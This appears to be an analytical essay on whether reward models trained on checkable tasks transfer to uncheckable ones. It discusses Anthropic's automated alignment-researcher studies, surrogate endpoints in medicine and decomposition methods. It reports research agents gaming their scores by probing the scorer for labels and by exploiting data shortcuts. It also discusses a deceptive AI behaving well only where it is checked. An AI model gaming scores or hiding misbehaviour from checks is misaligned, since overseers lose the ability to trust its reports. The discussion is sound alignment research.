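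The fourth rehearsal uses experts' answers to test judgements made without them, as in sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues used non-experts, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend the same design for research judgements that an expert can make and a non-expert can't. A tester can combine this design with leaving out a field. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), the system learns to predict experts' ratings of counselling sessions from two collections, then predicts them for a third. For comparison, the same system learns from other sessions in the third collection.

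This makes a fuzzy task measurable, but a reward model that shares the experts' misconceptions will score well, and nobody is available to check the experts' judgments.

### AI agents looking for a training method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested whether training recipes transfer. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the weak-to-strong problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model, trying to bring it as close as possible to the level it would reach with correct labels. Their score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the model reached that level.

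The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, which is a reward model's job. Two of the researchers had tuned four published methods for seven days, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods in fields the agents had not worked on, where the task was to judge whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the result of the human researchers' methods. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code.

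Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the larger model's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker in code than in mathematics. The results in chat and mathematics favored both methods, and only labels in code showed that one of them did harm. The researchers also retuned each method's settings in the new fields. If they used correct labels to do so, a developer in a field without such labels should expect worse results.

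The researchers then used one method at production scale to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which chat responses people found more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at production scale. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the larger model's preferences, which was to ask for a single letter, A or B, was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the whole approach, but in this case a good score on a small model did not predict success on a large one.

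The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In code, agents ran the programs, or grouped them by the model that had written them and learned which groups contained more correct ones. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the tricks.

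Wen and colleagues built separate tests with unfamiliar data to expose shortcuts. In mathematics, the unfamiliar problems came from a different, well-known competition, and in code they were harder than the ones used in training. Methods that exploited patterns in the data passed these tests too, because the most common answer was still often the right one. A laboratory could get the same false reassurance about proposals, where the most common opinion among language models may be a mistake they share. The researchers advise letting agents search across several fields and then testing the results on entirely new datasets.

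### Ten alignment failures

Transfer worked better in a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading.

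For each failure, the agents worked against three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement they achieved, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that achieved 20% on one and 45% on the other would score 30%, while one that achieved 80% and nothing would score zero.

The researchers kept a further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also reduced nearly all the failures in audits, in which an AI model invents new scenarios and scores the worst behaviour in each conversation. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

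An additional experiment suggests that these methods transferred because the agents had more than one benchmark to improve on. When agents working on prompt injection had only one, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two unseen prompt-injection benchmarks. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero.

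The April agents had also improved their methods on a single task, which may help explain why the two studies differ. But the August study set a lower bar, since a method only had to beat an untrained model to pass. By that standard, April's best method also passed in mathematics and code. The August study tested a smaller transfer too, from some tests of a failure to other tests of the same failure. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

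The August study also included a trial at production scale, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been improving the score on this same audit, so the trial shows the approach can work on a large model but does not test transfer.

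### How medicine tests its markers

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about is survival. Waiting for deaths can take years, so they often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A drug that improves the marker may not help patients live longer.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats, because they expected this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. It first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported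 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs even though they had suppressed the extra beats.

Extra heartbeats did predict which patients would die, but doctors had used them to predict the effect of a treatment. To test whether a marker can do this, statisticians collect many randomised trials, calculate the treatment's effect on the marker and on survival in each one, and check whether the first effect predicts the second. Daniel Sargent and colleagues (2005) did this for colon cancer in *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival as a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies*, using 18 trials with 20,898 patients. Their marker was the time patients survived without a relapse. The correlation between the two effects was 0.92, and in 23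 of 25 comparisons the marker and survival led to the same conclusion.

A reward model's score is also a marker. Showing that good responses score higher than bad ones is like showing that patients with extra heartbeats die more often. The equivalent of a drug trial is to train a policy against the reward model and compare the rise in the score with the rise in checked quality.

Chen and colleagues' August study contains a small version of this check. For two failures, prompt injection and deception, they ranked the agents' methods by benchmark score and audited four from different points in each ranking, where a lower audit score means safer behaviour. From the lowest-ranked method to the highest, the audit scores were 7.8, 5.6, 2.5 and 2.1 for prompt injection, and 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7 for deception. Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking, and further benchmark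 gains brought little or no benefit. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly improved the benchmark score but had a worse audit score than the untrained model's 7.5. With only four methods audited for each failure, the team could not establish whether the benefit levels off.

### The same check with five fields

Suppose a laboratory trains a policy against one reward model in each of five checkable fields, with the checkers hidden, and then measures how much the policy improved. The last column shows the improvement that a straight line fitted to the other four fields predicts for each field.

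| Field | Rise in reward score | Rise in correct answers (points) | Predicted from the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Programming | 3 | 11 | 12.3 |
| Physics | 4 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Law exams | 5 | 19 | 20.5 |

Every prediction is within two points of the true value, and the rise in reward score and the rise in quality have a correlation of 0.99. With this record, the reward score would look like an excellent surrogate endpoint. When the laboratory trains a policy to write research proposals, the reward score rises by 4. The line fitted to all five fields predicts that quality will rise by 15.8 points, with a 95% prediction interval from about 12 to 20.

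Now suppose that the reward model gives higher scores to confident claims in every field. In the five checkable fields, it can also detect most errors from the text, so the policy raises its score mainly by making fewer errors. In proposals, the reward model can't detect whether a study would work, so the policy raises its score by overselling, and quality falls by 6 points. Adding this result to the table would lower the correlation from 0.99 to 0.34, but the laboratory can't add it because nobody has the figure. The interval from 12 to 20 allows for the scatter among the five fields, but is valid only if proposals are a sixth field of the same kind.

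### The field that is never in the sample

Each of these tests compares predictions with verdicts, which came from the answer key for the held-out field, the solutions to the hard problems, the answers that arrived late, and the experts' opinions. Any sample of measured transfers, however large, therefore excludes fields without verdicts. The domain-adaptation bound has the same limit, because its last term requires correct answers on the uncheckable tasks.

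The tests estimate the chance that transfer succeeds in a field with verdicts, whereas the laboratory needs to know that chance for a field without them. The two are equal if having verdicts is unrelated to whether transfer succeeds, but there are reasons to expect a connection. A field may lack verdicts because the text doesn't settle the question, because experts disagree, or because the facts come to light only years later. Any of these can also cause a reward model to err.

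The limit is less severe for questions that somebody will eventually settle, because the reward model can judge them while they are still uncheckable and be tested once the answers are known. Those questions may not be representative of uncheckable questions in general, and the limit still applies in full to questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Does a steady trend count?

One reply is that if transfer has succeeded in field after field, those successes must be some evidence that it will succeed in the next, even if that field has no verdicts to check against. Whether they are evidence depends on what else could explain them. We can compare three hypotheses about the reward model.

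| Hypothesis | Chance of success in a checkable field | Chance of success in an uncheckable field |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 95% |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% |
| Reliable only where checkers exist | 95% | 10% |

Ten successes in ten checkable fields are about 613 times as likely if the reward model is reliable as if it is erratic, so they nearly rule out the second hypothesis. They are equally likely under the first and third hypotheses, so they give no evidence for one over the other.

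Suppose someone begins with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for the three hypotheses. The chance that transfer to research proposals will succeed is then about 56%, and the ten successes raise it only to 61%. If the starting probabilities were instead 30%, 68% and 2%, the ten successes would raise the chance from 63% to 90%. So the reply is right that a steady trend is evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how plausible the third hypothesis was to begin with, and the trend provides no information about that.

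The trend would be more informative if the laboratory ordered the fields by how long their tasks take to verify, from a minute to an hour, a day, a month and a year. If the reward model's accuracy held steady along this scale, that would count against the idea that it gets worse as checking gets harder.

But trends in judging ability do not always continue. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), on problems of medium difficulty, models that are better at solving are also steadily better at checking other models' solutions. On the hardest problems, which even the best models solved at most 60% of the time, checking ability levelled off, so a forecast based on the medium problems would have been too optimistic. Trends may also differ between models. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the gap between AI judges' accuracy in mathematics and in general subjects ranges from under 10% in some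 families of models to nearly 40% in others, so a trend fitted to one family could be far off for another.

Extending a trend also requires knowing where the new task belongs on the scale. A proposal whose study will take ten years lies beyond the last point the laboratory has measured, but the laboratory could at least make a forecast for it. It could not do so for a question that nobody will ever settle, because such a question has no position on the scale.

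## Should a reward model be trusted where nothing can be checked?

Success in checkable fields doesn't show whether a reward model is reliable everywhere or only where checkers exist. A laboratory has to judge on other grounds how likely each possibility is. Researchers who favour trust point to how AI systems learn and how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it, while critics point to mistakes that people don't notice and the harm they could cause.

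### Broad training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects skill on checkable tasks to spread to uncheckable ones, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He draws an analogy with the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and now covers many other tasks, and he expects that breadth to bring generalisation.

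Amodei puts the chance of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that anyone who stresses verification this much can't believe the models generalise. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." If he is wrong, he expects AI to do all the checkable tasks and only some of the others.

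The comparison with GPT-2 gives Amodei less support than he needs. Every text has a next word, so researchers could score both models on any kind of writing, and they saw narrow training fail and broad training succeed. That is good evidence of transfer from some checkable tasks to others. For tasks without a checker, Amodei relies on having seen transfer happen, which was possible only because someone could judge the work.

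Bowkis and colleagues, replying directly to Amodei, think this explains the successes he has in mind. They argue that models write well because developers trained them on similar tasks, using feedback from people, who judge writing reliably, or the models' own critiques. Success at writing is therefore little evidence that models will do well on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

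Neither side has isolated the cause. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did, which is consistent with both explanations. Amodei's argument was about policies. It extends to reward models only because many of them are themselves language models, and the same broad training might make them better judges.

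### How much spills over

Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how far gains on automatically graded tasks will spill over to other tasks. *AI in 2025* (2025), a review on LessWrong, says models improved at what developers had explicitly optimised, such as coding, but did not improve hugely at everything else. It says that after two years of training with checkers, the effect on tasks without one is "unclear".

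In the discussion below the post, its author guessed that the spillover is below 10%, where 100% means that tasks without a checker improve in full proportion to tasks with one. The author admitted that outsiders don't know which tasks companies train on, so they can't be sure which gains count as spillover.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis, was more optimistic. He guessed that for closely related tasks, a model would most likely need three to ten times as much practice on checkable work to improve as much as it would from direct practice. His example was training on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

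The two guesses may be closer or further apart than they look, depending on how performance grows with training. Suppose a model practises on 10,000 checkable problems and a tenfold penalty makes them worth 1,000 problems of direct practice. If every problem adds the same amount, the spillover is 10%, about what the post's author expects. But Amodei reports that results on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Counting from a single problem, 10,000 problems then give four such increases and 1,000 give three, so the spillover is 75%. Nobody has measured which curve holds for tasks without a checker.

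In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that this effort would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. Amodei answered in the interview that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill, and builds environments to get the breadth that produced generalisation in GPT-2.

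Other commentators fall in between. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* finds Amodei mostly right, but expects models to do less well on tasks unlike those in training. Ryan Greenblatt, interviewed in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), expects transfer from small, checkable AI research tasks to the rest of AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". A policy that transfers this well can be very useful, but a reward model has less room for error, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

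### Judging and producing

In his 2023 talk, Leike based his optimism on a different claim, that judging work is generally easier than producing it. A buyer can tell which smartphone is better without being able to build one, and spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. He conceded exceptions, such as encryption, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including AI safety research.

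Leike then described a ladder of tasks. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, and level-two tasks with the help of an AI assistant trained only on level one. For example, reviewers miss many bugs in a large code base, but they can usually confirm a bug when an assistant points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. An assistant trained on level two then helps people judge level three, and so on. He thought level two alone would achieve a lot, since it would yield research free of any flaw that people could confirm once it was pointed out.

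Even if evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, both may be too hard. Leike himself doubted that anyone has a good system for recognising good economic policy, and he guessed that people judge less well as tasks get harder.

Confirming that a proposal has a flaw is also easier than confirming that it has none, which a reward model must do to approve it. Suppose 50 of 100 proposals have a serious flaw, and an assistant finds 80% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. It finds 40 and clears 60 proposals, of which 10, or 17%, are flawed. If it finds only 20% of the flaws, it clears 90 proposals, of which 40, or 44%, are flawed. Reviewers who check its objections would find them all correct in both cases. The two assistants differ only in their detection rate, which testers can measure only for flaws that they or an expert can recognise.

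When people compare two outputs that they don't understand, even with help, they choose at random and their labels are worthless. A commenter on the forum post about Burns and colleagues' study suggests instead training a model to follow instructions on tasks that people can judge, then instructing it to do good work on the others. The commenter thinks a model would more naturally learn to follow instructions in general than to follow them only on tasks within human ability. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike similarly hopes that a model can generalise truth from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

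Besides the odd rule that the commenter dismisses, a model could learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction will approve of, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

### A neighbouring field with a checker

Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), proposes testing in a field that is as hard as the target but easier to check. Ansh argues that checkable fields are not necessarily easier. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as research on AI safety, and people may be better at judging it only because they have put more work into it. If so, developers could train and test on cryptography, where supervision is strong, and hope for transfer across fields instead of from easy problems to hard ones.

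This design also avoids a weakness of most tests of transfer. Weak-to-strong experiments use small models in place of people, and their results have to be extrapolated to future systems. A test in a neighbouring field can use the same AI system that developers plan to deploy, so its result only has to carry over from one field to another.

Whether a reward model can be trusted in a field with no checker depends largely on why the checker is missing. If too few people have worked on the field, the lack of a checker is little evidence about how well a reward model would do there, and a neighbouring field is a fair substitute for testing. If the text of a proposal isn't enough to determine whether the proposal is good, a neighbouring field where the text is enough is a poor substitute. The laboratory's proposals for studying honesty seem to have both problems.

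Cryptography also provides only partial ground truth. A successful attack proves that a design is weak, but a design that nobody has broken may still fall to a better attacker. Ansh admits to knowing little about the field and limits the argument. Transfer from cryptography to another branch of computer science seems plausible, but transfer to population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of different numbers of people, may be harder than transfer from easy problems to hard ones. An AI system that was deliberately deceiving its developers could also recognise the checkable field and behave well only there.

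Developers would also need several neighbours, because methods that Anthropic's research agents tuned to one setting didn't always work in others.

### Errors that nobody gets to correct

Science has progressed despite bad judgement because experiments eventually corrected mistakes such as the belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such correction works well where researchers can easily test hypotheses, as in physics, and less well where they can't, as in parts of psychology. They think it works badly for deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe, because releasing an unsafe one may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

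Their concern is a plan in which each generation of AI does much of the research needed to align the next. Suppose the safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous system 5% of the time, independently in each generation. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Independence is a generous assumption, because a system that got through by mistake would help to write the next assessment.

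How much accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on what follows from its verdict. If acting on a correct verdict gains $G$ and acting on a wrong one loses $L$, acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a correct verdict satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

A laboratory that funds a poor study loses some months of work. If that loss about equals the gain from a good study, a reward model that is right more than half the time is worth using. If a wrong release does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the reward model has to be right 99.9% of the time. Showing that accuracy at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 checked verdicts without an error, all on decisions of the same kind as the release.

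Developers can reply that they do iterate, releasing models every few months and fixing what goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. But they worry that the methods developers refine this way may not work on systems more capable than people.

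### Breaking the task into parts

If nobody can judge a whole task, people may still be able to judge its parts. Leike's ladder, or *recursive reward modelling*, is one way to do this. *Debate*, which Engels and colleagues used as one of their games, is another, because the judge has to settle only the point that decides the disagreement between the two AI systems. An audience member at Leike's talk described an informal version of debate. Physicists often said things about quantum gravity that this person found hard to follow, and getting two of them to argue with each other helped.

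This treatment works only partly for the laboratory's proposals. A judge can ask whether a proposed study has enough data, whether its code does what the text claims and whether its conclusion would follow from its results. The laboratory can test the reward model on all three questions using cases with known answers. But the laboratory also has to ask whether the study's measure of honesty tracks honesty in real use, and that question is as fuzzy as the original one.

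Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods assume a person can give a clear and correct verdict on every part. They still consider decomposition useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and regard it as an open question how often that holds for safety research. An example shows how much depends on the hardest part. Suppose a judge is right about whole proposals 60% of the time. After splitting, the judge is right 95% of the time on each of the three crisp parts and 70% on the fuzzy one. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the verdict, the combined verdict is right

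$$0.95^3 \times 0.70 \approx 0.60$$

of the time, so splitting has gained nothing. If an assistant raises the fuzzy part to 85%, the result is 73%.

Their second objection concerns how to put the parts back together. Debate was designed for claims that break down into a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose three separate tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the system if it is false, the chance that all three miss it is about 5.1%, some 50 times higher.

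Such links can be hard to find. The assessors may share biases, and AI agents share weights, training data, or the errors of a reward model that trained them all. Bowkis and colleagues add that results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two papers are then independent, so comparing the papers in pairs would reveal no link. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if their errors were fully independent.

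Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but choosing them is another fuzzy judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a body of research into a few new outputs, then scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. That score is checkable, but it measures how faithful the outputs are to the research, so a faithful summary of mistaken research would score well.

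### A theory in place of a check

Training on a stand-in task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, has a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the stand-in is no better than the tests behind it. If those tests catch false statements but not misleading omissions, a policy could predict every result correctly and still design studies that overlook omissions.

They see two ways to find out whether such training works. Developers could get better at judging the real task, for instance by decomposition. Or they could understand generalisation so well that they can predict the outcome without judging it, a route for which Bowkis and colleagues cite Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

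People sometimes trust theories in cases that can't be checked. Astronomers calculate when eclipses occurred before anyone kept records, and nobody doubts the dates much, because the motions of the Moon and the Earth don't depend on whether someone was watching. A theory of generalisation would likewise have to hold whether or not a task has a checker. It would have to identify which features of a response drive the reward model's score, and explain why those features track quality in proposals as well as in programs.

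No theory yet explains when reward models can be trusted on uncheckable tasks. Even on a task with known answers, Razin and colleagues found that a plausible explanation of how reward models differ was wrong. Researchers could also test a theory only on checkable tasks, so they couldn't choose between two theories that agree on those tasks and differ elsewhere. But a theory can make risky predictions, which a list of successes cannot. If it correctly predicts which checkable tasks a reward model will fail, and by how much, it rules out many rival theories that would also fit a simple pass.

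For training on a stand-in task, the theory would have to support three claims: that skill at the stand-in correlates with skill at the real task, that this correlation persists when the system moves from training to use, and that the skill itself persists too. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two because developers can keep training a system on data from its actual use. This doesn't help with the first claim, since those data don't show how well the system did the real task.

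### Four cases

These arguments apply with different force depending on why the laboratory has no verdict.

Trust is easiest to justify where answers can be checked but checking is expensive, because the laboratory can draw real tasks at random and pay to have them checked. This avoids assuming that accuracy in one field carries over to another. If the laboratory checks 59 tasks and finds no error, it can say with 95% confidence that the reward model errs on fewer than 5% of such tasks. At $20,000 a check, that costs about $1.2 million, and the laboratory has to repeat the exercise when further training changes the policy. Greenblatt describes a cheaper option for AI research, in which models practise on experiments that train a model the size of GPT-2 on only eight graphics processors. What is learned on small experiments may not carry over to large ones, so the laboratory still needs some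 checks at full scale.

**Some outcomes can be checked later.** Two of Amodei's doubtful examples are of this kind. A mission to Mars arrives or it doesn't, and a gene-editing tool works in the laboratory or fails. A reward model can help to choose among plans if the harm from a bad choice would be tolerable, and people can use its record over time to judge whether it deserves more weight. Time may also show whether an AI system will turn on its developers after release, but if it does, they would find out through the harm itself. Bowkis and colleagues' argument against relying on iteration fully applies in that case.

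Where only experts can give the verdict, the laboratory can use sandwiching, but the result is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. That judgement is more reliable in a field like physics, where experiments have repeatedly corrected the experts, than in one that rarely finds out when it was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention ways to improve the judgements, including the Delphi method, a structured procedure for pooling expert opinion, but expect them to fall short because human judgement is itself limited. The level of agreement among experts also limits what a test can show. A reward model that matched the human researchers' 77% on TASTE might be as good as a typical researcher or might share the researchers' blind spots.

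**In some cases, nobody will ever judge whether the answer is right.** Burns and colleagues assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving hard philosophical questions about human values. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI Superalignment weak-to-strong generalization* suspects that the AI researcher itself will have to solve them, and asks how anyone would know that it had. Another participant replies that people could confine such a system to uncontroversial goals such as life extension. This avoids the problem only until someone needs those questions answered.

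The answers to some questions in this last group depend only on people's preferences. If a city asks its residents which of two park designs they like better, a reward model that predicts their choice has the right answer. Leike hopes that AI systems will eventually do the rest of the evaluation, so that people only have to express what they want. He adds that expressing this is also hard when people don't understand what the options would lead to.

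For the questions that do have a hidden fact, distrust of the reward model is no reason to trust people, who can't check the answers either. Which to trust more depends on whose errors are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect people's errors to be easier to catch, because reviewers recognise human mistakes more readily than alien ones, human researchers produce less work to review, and their work has had less training to look right. The last of these reasons depends on how developers use the reward model. If they use its score only to choose which proposals people should read closely, and never train a policy to raise it, the proposals don't become steadily better at exploiting its mistakes.
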